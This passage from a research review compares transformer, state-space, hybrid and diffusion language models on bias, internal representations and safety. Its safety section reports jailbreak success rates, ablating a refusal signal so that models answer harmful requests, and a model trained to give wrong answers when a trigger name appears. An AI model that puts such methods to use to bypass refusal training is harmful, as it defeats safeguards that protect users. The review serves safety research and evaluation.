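For nurses, GPT-2 averaged 1.2 gendered words among its five most important tokens, and the smaller Mamba averaged about 0.3. Both Mamba models relied less on gendered words than any of the transformers. But the smaller Mamba barely differed from RoBERTa, while the three transformers differed far more from one another. The use of attention can't explain the difference between GPT-2 and RoBERTa, because both models use it.

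The models also differed in their pretraining data and objectives, since RoBERTa and T5 learned by filling in missing text. The method for tracing predictions may also matter, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed theirs specifically for Mamba. The table is therefore weak evidence that recurrence reduces gender bias. The gendered words that the smaller Mamba relied on to identify nurses were all female, so it still leaned in the stereotyped direction.

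### Bias in models and in their training text

Another approach is to measure the same bias in the models and in the text they learn from. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 language models complete sentences starting with "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. They labeled human-written sentences from four large text collections, including the Pile, in the same way.

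The odds of a sentence being positive were 1.93 times as high for "We are" as for "They are" in the models' output, and 1.68 times as high in the human text. If 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, these ratios would make about 45% of the models' "We are" sentences positive and 42% of people's. The odds of a sentence being negative were higher for "They are", by a factor of 2.15 in the models' output and 1.69 in the human text. About three quarters of the models did not differ from the human average by a statistically significant amount, though this doesn't prove that the biases were equally strong.

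Writers in French often use masculine nouns for people of any gender. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) found that the language models it tested did this about as often as human writers.

These matches are to be expected if models copy biases from their training text, but they don't test whether architecture matters, because all 56 models in the first study were transformers. They also don't show which text causes which bias. Comparing models trained on different text is a little more informative. Galactica, a transformer trained largely on scientific text, scored 51.9% for gender on CrowS-Pairs, while Meta's OPT, also a transformer, scored 65.7%. Galactica's developers suggest that OPT learned more discriminatory associations from Reddit. However, the two models also differ in size and other details, and their scores for sexual orientation were almost the same (77.4% and 78.6%).

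### Retraining on altered text

Changing the training text and retraining the model gives better evidence about causes. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2, a transformer whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They measured bias by asking the model which person the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They picked sentences for which the model chose the right person with the stereotyped pronoun and the wrong person with the other one.

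The researchers then repeated a short stretch of training from an earlier checkpoint. In documents that mentioned the professions concerned, they changed only the stereotyped pronouns, switching them to the opposite gender. As a baseline, they repeated the same stretch with the original text, because they had picked sentences on which the model was biased and some of that bias could have disappeared by chance. With the changed pronouns, the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and for both male- and female-stereotyped professions.

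The swap reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. In a parallel experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", just before the model would have learned the fact. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always giving the most common answer. Models evidently don't learn associations only from recent text that mentions both halves together. They may also learn them from earlier documents or chains of related facts, for example.

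Fine-tuning experiments show that text can also make a bias much stronger. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two other model families on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a negative sentence rose from 1.82 to 6.5 times as high for "They are" as for "We are". After fine-tuning on tweets with both the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" removed, GPT-2's biases were about as strong as before fine-tuning, or weaker. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reports that further training on gender-balanced text cut one bias score for BERT from 1.27 to 0.08, with similar improvements in related models.

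All these experiments used transformers. They show that training text can cause or weaken a bias, but not that changing the text would have the same effect on a recurrent model.

### Direction, strength and storage

Much of this evidence is easier to reconcile if we separate the direction of a bias from its strength. In the nurse example, the direction is which pronoun the model gives a higher probability, "she" or "he", and the strength is the size of the difference. The retraining experiments suggest that data largely determines the direction. Data also affects the strength, as the partisan tweets show, but so can architecture and training methods. The survey *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) found few studies of architecture. One of them measured more gender bias in larger versions of GPT-2, and another found that small models trained to imitate larger ones had stronger biases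 than the originals.

Models whose biases differ in strength may still make largely the same errors. Suppose one model gives "she" a probability of 90% when referring to a nurse, and another gives it 60%. If both always choose the more probable word, both will use "she" for every nurse and be wrong in the same cases. The second model's weaker bias helps only if someone looks at its probabilities or samples several answers from it.

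The survey reports that gender bias in GPT-2 tended to be concentrated in a small number of neurons and attention heads. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for such neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 by training a classifier to distinguish stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences using the models' internal activity. A small group of neurons accounted for much of the classifier's success, but switching them off barely changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. A neuron can apparently carry information about a stereotype without being necessary for the model to express it.

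Mamba may store associations differently from transformers. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, disabled parts of a small Mamba model's internal activity and measured its perplexity on factual prompts (higher means worse predictions). On prompts about capital cities, perplexity rose from 40 to 231. The corresponding test on a transformer of similar size lowered it from 121 to 79. They conclude that Mamba's knowledge depends on relatively few parts of its activity. However, the two models had different training data, and it is unclear whether the disabled parts were equivalent. The experiment also tested only factual prompts, so it is not yet known whether Mamba stores stereotypes the same way. If it does, developers might need different edits to remove the same stereotype from a Mamba model and a transformer,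 even if both learned it from the same text.

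## Comparisons of what models represent internally

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing models' outputs. Researchers can also record the activity that inputs produce inside each network and check whether two networks organize those inputs the same way. If they do, the models may have learned the same concepts, which would be a reason to suspect they share mistakes too.

### How to compare two networks

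Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers. Comparing two networks' lists number by number is meaningless because the lists may differ in length and the same position can have a different role in each.

One solution is to compare the distances between items. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) uses names of animals as an example. Researchers give two models the words "dog", "cat", "wolf" and "jellyfish", then check whether the words that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Three measures of this kind are common:

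- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distance between every pair of items in each network and correlates the two sets of distances.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also uses all the pairs, but the broadest patterns in the data dominate the score.
- Mutual nearest neighbors finds the k items closest to each item in both networks and reports the share they have in common. If 3 of an item's 10 nearest neighbors are the same, its score is 0.3.

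The other solution is to look for a map from one network's space to the other's. In model stitching, researchers pass an input through the early layers of one network, convert the result with a learned linear map and feed it into the later layers of the other. If the combined network works well, the first network's representation contains the information that the second network's later layers use. A rigid map is a stricter test because it can rotate the points but not stretch them. Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation.

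### Similarity that arises by chance

All these methods can find similarity between unrelated networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proved that the expected chance score for nearest neighbors is k / (n − 1), where n is the number of items. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01. CKA has a bigger problem, because its chance score grows with d, the number of values in each representation. If two networks produced nothing but independent, normally distributed random numbers, their CKA would be about

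d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items and 1,024 values, networks that have nothing in common score 0.5 by chance. Activity in real networks is less random, so their chance scores differ, but wider networks still tend to look more alike.

Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

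A learned linear map can usually match the representations of two unrelated networks perfectly if each representation has at least as many values as there are items, so researchers have to test the map on items that weren't used to fit it. Rigid maps are less able to match unrelated networks, but Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes distance, which relies on a rigid map, also depends on width.

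Their correction works for any measure. They shuffle one network's items. In a comparison of pictures and captions, this pairs each picture with a random caption. They then recompute the final score, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (score − t) / (1 − t), or zero if the score is below t. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

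### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their training data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, so capable vision and language models should come to represent the event in the same way.

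They proved a version of this for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. The proof covers models that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. For an ideal model, the similarity between observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If two events occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information is ln(8), or about 2.1. Their pictures also occur together eight times as often as chance, and so do their captions, so a model trained on the pictures and a model trained on the captions learn the same similarity between the events. The proof fails if a picture shows something its caption leaves out, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

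For real networks, they argue less formally that few representations are good for many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. The bias toward simple functions described earlier would narrow the choice further.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. The models that did well on many tasks had more similar internal representations than the weak ones did. They also gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest nearest-neighbor score was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether that score reflects strong alignment with some noise or simply poor alignment.

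### The study of 59 scientific models

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for convergence among the representations of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of the models read a molecule as a string of text and others take the positions of its atoms in space, yet their representations were partly similar. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more closely its representations resembled those of the best model.

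The study also found that, on materials like those in the training data, models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models that shared only an architecture. On molecules unlike the training data, the models grouped by architecture instead. This fits the theory described earlier, in which shared data constrains models on familiar inputs and inductive bias matters more on unfamiliar ones.

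Using a different architecture may not help much on unfamiliar inputs. Almost all the models performed poorly on unfamiliar molecules, and their representations lacked much of the same information. Agreement among them would therefore be weak evidence that they were right.

The count of 59 models overstates their variety. The 59 include three language models that each appear three times with different prompts, a random baseline, and many versions of a few designs. Most of the others are released models that differ in several ways at once, so the study can't isolate causes as well as matched training runs could.

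### Criticisms and re-analyses

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with their correction for chance. Language models' ability correlated at 0.86 with their CKA scores against vision models before the correction, and at 0.45 after it. The correlation with nearest-neighbor scores stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart those items are.

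*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this analysis compares local links with global distances, which changes two things at once. The paper instead uses a global measure that ignores distances. It links all the items in each network into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that the two trees share. This count still tended to rise with model capacity after calibration, so agreement extends beyond close neighbors.

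The scores fell when You and colleagues also required the distances to match, but some of their tests were very strict. They multiplied the weight of each shared link by exp(−|ln r| / τ), where r is the ratio of the two distances and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a distance is 10% longer in one network, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 but less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01, a setting they call moderate.

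*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) made the most damaging criticism, which is that in a set of only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, the share of neighbors common to a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a large set, the nearest neighbor of a car picture might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model. The remaining overlap is still far above chance, so the models' representations match on broad categories. The most recent language models also didn't continue the original trend when the researchers measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests.

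Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed much closer, with scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. In another test, six language models from different families ranked the similarities within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The criticism therefore applies mainly to convergence between vision and language models, and gives little reason to expect two language models to differ.

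Other critics accept the alignment but question what it means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* rejects the inference from aligned representations to an underlying reality, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. In contrast, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among models that predict how a visual environment changes, with limits that depend on architecture.

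### What convergence would mean for different training data

If the hypothesis is right, the errors of two models trained on different data would be less independent than one might expect. Both datasets describe the same world, so two capable models could form much the same representations even if their training sets shared no documents. Quanta Magazine notes that models trained on the same data may become alike only because they learn its quirks. Convergence between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world.

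However, datasets can share errors and omissions as well as facts. A web crawl and a library of books may contain many of the same misconceptions, and both leave out whatever nobody wrote down. Models that converged on reality would make fewer errors overall, and Huh and colleagues expect larger models to make fewer false statements. But many of the remaining errors would probably come from flaws common to all the available data, so a second model would often repeat them.

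Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that training models on different types of data, such as text and images, would preserve more differences between them than training them on different documents. But a model trained only on images can't check most of what a language model writes.

### Transformer tools on recurrent models

Researchers developed most tools for studying language models' internals on transformers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that many of them don't directly apply to Mamba and RWKV. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of these tools on recurrent models, and all three worked to some extent:

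- **Steering.** The researchers computed the average difference in activity between examples with and without a certain behavior, then added it to the model's activity as it ran. This changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer pretrained on the same dataset. It had little effect on some behaviors, including refusal, whose internal representation comes up again in the safety tests below.
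- **Reading predictions early.** A learned linear map can turn the activity of a middle layer into a prediction of the next token. These predictions improved steadily from layer to layer in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers.
- **Finding hidden knowledge.** The researchers trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". Simple classifiers trained on prompts with "Alice" instead could often still find the right answer in the model's internal activity.

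These results show that recurrent models store this information in a form that simple linear methods can read. They don't show that the models share representations, because the researchers fitted each tool separately to each model. The architectures also share a relevant feature, which is that each layer adds its output to a running total.

Other tools need more adaptation. Mamba has no attention heads, so Mohan and colleagues derived a substitute from its state updates. They used it to help find a bottleneck in the model. Amplifying the activity at the bottleneck improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

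### Matching features and circuits

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the internal representations of a Pythia transformer with 160 million weights and a Mamba model with 130 million, both trained on the Pile. For each layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the layer's activity down into a few features from a dictionary of 24,576. A feature might respond to a punctuation mark or to a particular topic. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

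| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| One Pythia model, autoencoders trained twice | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 compared with changing the seed. This is good evidence that small models of both types learn mostly the same features from the same text, and repeating the experiment with RWKV supported this. But the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, while more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The autoencoders can also miss rare features, which may be the ones that differ. Both models had the same training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether different text would have produced different features.

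Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and A appears again, the model should predict B. In a transformer, one attention head records which token came before B, and another uses that record to find B when A reappears. Mamba's procedure is the same in outline, but it uses a convolution to combine A and B one position after B and writes the result to the state, where the model can retrieve it later.

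Yet Mamba is much worse than a transformer at looking up entries in a phone book, as described earlier. Two architectures can therefore have similar features and circuits but fail on different inputs.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report an even closer match, with 99.98% of a Mamba model's features aligned with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. This is weak evidence of similarity because the threshold for alignment was low. The researchers scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. The best matches scored only 0.23 to 0.41, and they chose 0.35 as the threshold after seeing this range. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is inactive on almost half of the tokens that activate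 the other. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance, and the study has no chance baseline.

### Equal accuracy with different internals

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on identical batches containing all ten digits.

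In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by an average of 0.139, measured as 1 minus the average CKA across two layers. In a longer experiment with five pairs, some difference remained after 50,000 updates on the shared data.

This very small experiment used one simple architecture and an easy task, and the networks in each pair differed only in the order of their early training. After 10,000 shared updates, the networks had similar average error rates across all 20 pairs, 1.40% and 1.52%, but disagreed on 2.74% of images. If these figures come from the same test images, at most about one error in eight was on an image that both networks got wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that networks with similar accuracy can make different errors than that networks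 with identical behavior can differ internally.

The theorem mentioned at the start is stronger evidence for the second claim because it proves that two models can give nearly the same probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. Koepke and colleagues also cite two studies from 2025 in which networks remained functionally compatible even though their representations did not align.

Researchers have to compare two models' answers to find out whether they make the same mistakes, because models with similar representations can still make different ones. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar representations are, three broad patterns accounted for 80% of the weight. Two language models could share such patterns and still give different dates for the same battle, because one wrong date hardly changes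 the overall similarity.

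## Safety tests of state-space, hybrid and diffusion language models

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid inventing facts, but every model sometimes fails at both. If a state-space model and a transformer failed on different requests, developers could use each to catch some of the other's failures. Researchers have tested several newer designs for these failures, but rarely in a way that separates the effects of architecture from those of training.

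### Which models are not pure transformers

Hybrids are now common among large open models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines public hybrids with up to 397 billion weights. The table gives the designs of several well-known models, using descriptions from that paper and from Merrill and colleagues.

| Model | Layers that combine information across positions |
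|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer |
| Kimi Linear | 75% recurrent, 25% attention |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 85% Mamba-2, 15% attention |
| Falcon-H1 | Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer |
| Zamba2 | Mamba-2, with a few attention blocks that share weights |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mamba only |

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) also count Jamba among the industrial-scale hybrids. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), frontier developers combine recurrent layers either with a few full attention layers or with attention that covers only a window of recent text. The second design has a fixed-size memory, so the limit on copying long texts also applies to it.

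*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) lists LLaDA, Dream, SDAR and Fast-dLLM v2 as recent open diffusion language models. Google DeepMind has also built one, Gemini Diffusion, and Inception Labs has built Mercury. LLaDA and Dream are both transformers, so tests of them provide no evidence about the effects of recurrence.

### Safety training matters more than the comparisons allow for

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be a good pair for a safety test. Merrill and colleagues used identical data for the last two stages of post-training and made only a small change to the first, adding tool-use examples for the hybrid. But they did not test safety, which they name as a limitation.

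The test will have to compare Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid at the same stage of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The rate was 39.0% before post-training, 3.0% after the first stage of instruction tuning and 3.9% in the final instruction-tuned model. The final reasoning model, which has the same architecture, gave unsafe answers 7.6% of the time. Olmo Hybrid's last stage was training on pairs of better and worse answers. That stage made Olmo 3 less safe, and the reinforcement learning Olmo 3 then went through partly reversed the effect.

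Pretraining can matter too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the final part of a small OLMo 2 model's pretraining data, gave every version the same post-training, and compared their refusal rates. Researchers could test architecture the same way by keeping all the data fixed and replacing the attention layers.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 released models from 13 families, using 4.6 million queries. Many of the queries used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ranked by their worst results, the three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. All three reason before answering and have a mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, and Qwen3-Next is also a hybrid.

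Li and colleagues do not attribute the safety results to architecture, because the developers' safety data and training methods aren't comparable. Some dense models, such as Gemma 3 27B, were safer than several larger mixture-of-experts models. One of those larger models was the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, which started from the same pretrained model as the version in the top three, so architecture can't explain the difference between the two versions.

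Three Qwen models from 2025 illustrate the problem. All three are mixture-of-experts models that reason before answering. The table shows how often they gave unsafe responses when Li and colleagues added misleading text to the end of the request or to the start of the response.

| Model | Attention | Text added to the request | Text added to the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, April | In every layer | 16.8% | 35.0% |
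| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, July | In every layer | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, September | Hybrid | 5.8% | 10.5% |

The first two models have the same architecture, yet their rates differ by 15 and 20 percentage points. The hybrid's rates are within 5 points of the July model's, higher on one test and lower on the other. The hybrid is also larger and was trained differently, so even these small differences may not be due to recurrence.

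Post-training can also make a model less safe. After DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 70B to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, Llama's rate of unsafe responses to one type of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Reinforcement learning could widen differences in safety further if small differences between runs grow, as described earlier.

One published role-play jailbreak succeeded every time against Gemma 3, Ministral 3, openPangu and Seed-OSS, which come from four different companies. Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model, was unusually vulnerable to requests disguised by encoding, but so was GPT-OSS-20B, which is not a hybrid of this kind.

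### Moving a harm detector between architectures

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether different architectures represent harmful requests in the same way. They compared two transformers, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with the state-space model Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent model RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2. All have about 7 or 8 billion weights.

They first trained a linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using Llama's internal activity. To apply this classifier to Falcon-Mamba, they ran the same prompts through both models and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activity. A rotation is a stricter test than an ordinary linear map.

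The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector from Llama scored 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts instead, the scores fell to 0.33, 0.43 and 0.52.

The detector might have relied on suspicious words, so the researchers also tested it on harmful and harmless prompts matched for length, wording and sentence structure. A classifier that used only these surface features scored 0.54, but the detector from Llama still scored 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba.

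In a harder test, they fitted both the detector and the rotation with one category of harmful prompt left out at a time, such as prompts about privacy. On the categories left out, the detector from Llama averaged 0.95, the same as one trained directly on Falcon-Mamba. Both did worst on discrimination, with scores of 0.75 and 0.78.

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that if the map had only found Falcon-Mamba's own harm signal, it would not have matched Falcon-Mamba's detector so closely across categories. This argument is weak, because two detectors that picked up the same signal in the same model would naturally do poorly on the same categories. The result also doesn't establish that Llama has trouble with discrimination, since both detectors read Falcon-Mamba's activity.

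The match also depends on rescaling. Before fitting the rotation, the researchers standardized each dimension of both models' activity, which stretches some dimensions and shrinks others. Without this step, the refusal signal transferred from Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and the one from Mistral had 0.35. With it, both reached 0.998. The models' structures therefore match after a rotation and a change of scale, which is a looser relationship than a rotation alone.

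The method is most useful when a new model has few labeled examples. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on harmless prompts, the detector from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar category, while one trained on Falcon-Mamba with the same small number of labels caught 62.8%. The comparison favors the Llama detector because it also had plentiful labels for Llama, but a developer who already has a detector for a transformer would have that advantage too. The method showed no benefit on familiar kinds of harm.

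### Do the models use the signal to refuse?

Information in a model doesn't always affect its behavior, so Bosco and Srinivasan interfered with the refusal signal they had moved from Llama and measured how often each model answered harmful requests. As a control, they interfered with a random direction in the model's activity.

| Model and location | No interference | Refusal signal | Random direction |
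|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The result for Falcon-Mamba is good evidence that the signal helps control refusal, because the random direction had almost no effect. The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker because the random direction alone made it answer about a third of the harmful requests, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model at a sensitive point. The difference between the effects of the two directions was still larger than chance would explain. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each have only one safety-trained version, so the researchers couldn't check whether another would behave the same way.

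They also tried strengthening the signal whenever a detector flagged a prompt. On one jailbreak, this reduced Falcon-Mamba's rate of unsafe answers from 98% to 5% and Mistral's from 98% to 14%. RWKV-6's rate fell from 47.5% to 27.5%, but with only 40 prompts the confidence intervals overlap. As a defense, the method was no better than answering flagged prompts with a fixed refusal.

### Where to read the signal

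Where researchers can find the refusal signal depends on the architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan got a usable signal from a layer's output before the model added it to the running total of all the layers' outputs. They used the output of attention in the transformers and the output of the block that updates the state in Falcon-Mamba. RWKV-6 has two suitable places in each layer. In Zamba2, the Mamba layers gave much stronger results than the attention layers.

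When the researchers estimated the signal from the running total and strengthened it by the same amount, Falcon-Mamba usually produced repetitive nonsense. Where they strengthened the signal mattered much less. When they estimated it from the new output, Falcon-Mamba gave unsafe answers 6% of the time, whether they strengthened it there or in the running total. A safety tool designed for a transformer can therefore fail on another architecture because it measures in the wrong place, even if both models contain the same signal.

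Attention may have little to do with refusal even in transformers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied selected weights from safety-trained transformers into their counterparts without safety training and traced refusal largely to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Bosco and Srinivasan also found a usable refusal signal in these layers' output. Hybrids usually keep feed-forward layers, which could help explain why refusal survives when developers replace attention. Falcon-Mamba has no such layers, though, so this can't be the full explanation.

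### Shared architecture or shared data

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that refusal has a common representation across architectures, and describe their work as a causal test of the Platonic representation hypothesis. Shared training data could produce the same result, and the study doesn't control for it. The five models may have learned from much of the same web text, and their developers may have used similar refusal examples in post-training.

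Some of Bosco and Srinivasan's results suggest that the harm signal comes largely from pretraining. They could detect harmful prompts in Mamba models that had no safety training, with scores from 0.89 to 0.99, and got a score of 1.00 on Codestral-Mamba, a code model that rarely refuses anything. Codestral-Mamba seems to have learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without learning to refuse the harmful ones, which they attribute to its light safety training.

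Sharing the signal did not make the models equally safe. With no added defense, the jailbreak mentioned above succeeded on 98% of requests to both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, but on only 25% of requests to Llama. A stronger role-play attack succeeded on 98% of requests to Falcon-Mamba, 97% to Mistral and 1% to Llama. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, thus behaved much more like Mistral than Llama did, although Mistral and Llama are both transformers. If Falcon-Mamba and Mistral received the same requests, the first attack succeeded against both models on at least 96% of them. Llama would have been a far better check on Mistral than Falcon-Mamba was.

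The detectors sometimes failed in different ways. A well-known role-play prompt stopped RWKV-6's detector from flagging anything. The detector on Zamba2's Mamba layers flagged every harmless prompt written in the style of a jailbreak, even after extra training that fixed this problem in the other models. The tests covered only one version of each model, so they cannot show whether architecture caused these failures.

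### Invented facts

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with recurrent models and found that both hallucinate, or produce false or unsupported statements. The architectures sometimes differed considerably in which situations led to hallucination and how easily the researchers could induce it.

Guo and Tan made a more controlled comparison for diffusion models. Dream's developers started from the trained weights of Qwen 2.5, so Dream began with the same knowledge as Qwen. The other pair, LLaDA and Llama 3, is less closely matched because their training data differ, as noted earlier. The researchers asked all four models factual questions based on Wikipedia and asked them to describe animals, plants and medicines that don't exist. The table shows how often the models answered correctly before instruction tuning, and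 how often they treated the invented names as real before and after tuning.

| Model | Objective | Correct answers | Invented names accepted, before tuning | Invented names accepted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Next token | 10.3% | 73.4% | 96.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 3.9% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next token | 9.1% | 94.1% | 79.6% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 6.0% | 98.5% | 48.0% |

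Before instruction tuning, both diffusion models did worse than their counterparts. Guo and Tan suggest this was partly because the diffusion models couldn't revise a word once they had filled it in. But converting Qwen into Dream required further training, which may have changed the information stored in the model. The researchers also had the diffusion models fill in longer stretches of text at once than they had been trained to handle.

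After instruction tuning, the diffusion models accepted fewer invented names than their counterparts, but not necessarily because they were better at recognizing that the names were invented. Dream often gave a stock refusal to discuss medicines, and in another test it refused nearly every question or returned an empty answer. Post-training can therefore reverse the apparent effect of the training objective.

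Before tuning, the new objective would have provided almost no protection against false agreement. The acceptance rates alone imply that at least 92.5% of the invented names were accepted by both Qwen and Dream. Even with independent errors, the overlap would have been 92.6%, because both models were nearly always wrong, though they could still have invented different details.

The diffusion models also failed in ways that ordinary models don't. People examined 200 of their broken outputs and found answers that stopped abruptly, fragments the model had never properly filled in, and sudden changes of subject, such as to a coding tutorial. Unfinished fragments appeared in 60% of LLaDA's broken outputs, and changes of subject in 58% of Dream's. A model with a different training objective would be unlikely to repeat these errors, but readers can also spot them more easily than plausible false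 statements.

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures. The diffusion model Dimple and the autoregressive model LLaVA-Next learned from the same multimodal data, but 19.6% of the objects mentioned in Dimple's captions weren't in the picture, compared with 14.5% for LLaVA-Next. When the researchers made Dimple write from left to right without changing its weights, its rate fell to 16.2%, so the order of generation accounts for about two thirds of the gap. The rest could come from differences between the underlying language models.

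Dream-VL, another diffusion model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the study at 11.7%, so diffusion doesn't always make hallucination worse. Atabuzzaman and Thomas also report that autoregressive models tend to answer "yes" too often and that diffusion models reverse this tendency. Their figures support this mainly for older autoregressive models. When half of the correct answers were "yes", two newer autoregressive models, LLaVA-Next (39%) and Qwen2.5-VL (33%), also answered "yes" too rarely, and most of the diffusion models were between 35% and 39%.

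Some biases differed between diffusion models with the same kind of objective. For example, gender bias ran in opposite directions in different model families, which suggests that data or other training choices mattered. Researchers appear to have paid much less attention to whether architecture affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

### Protecting recurrent memory

Hostile text can corrupt the fixed-size state in recurrent memory, which creates security weaknesses that pure transformers lack but hybrids can inherit. A transformer should therefore be a useful check on a state-space model for this kind of failure, even if both learned from the same data.

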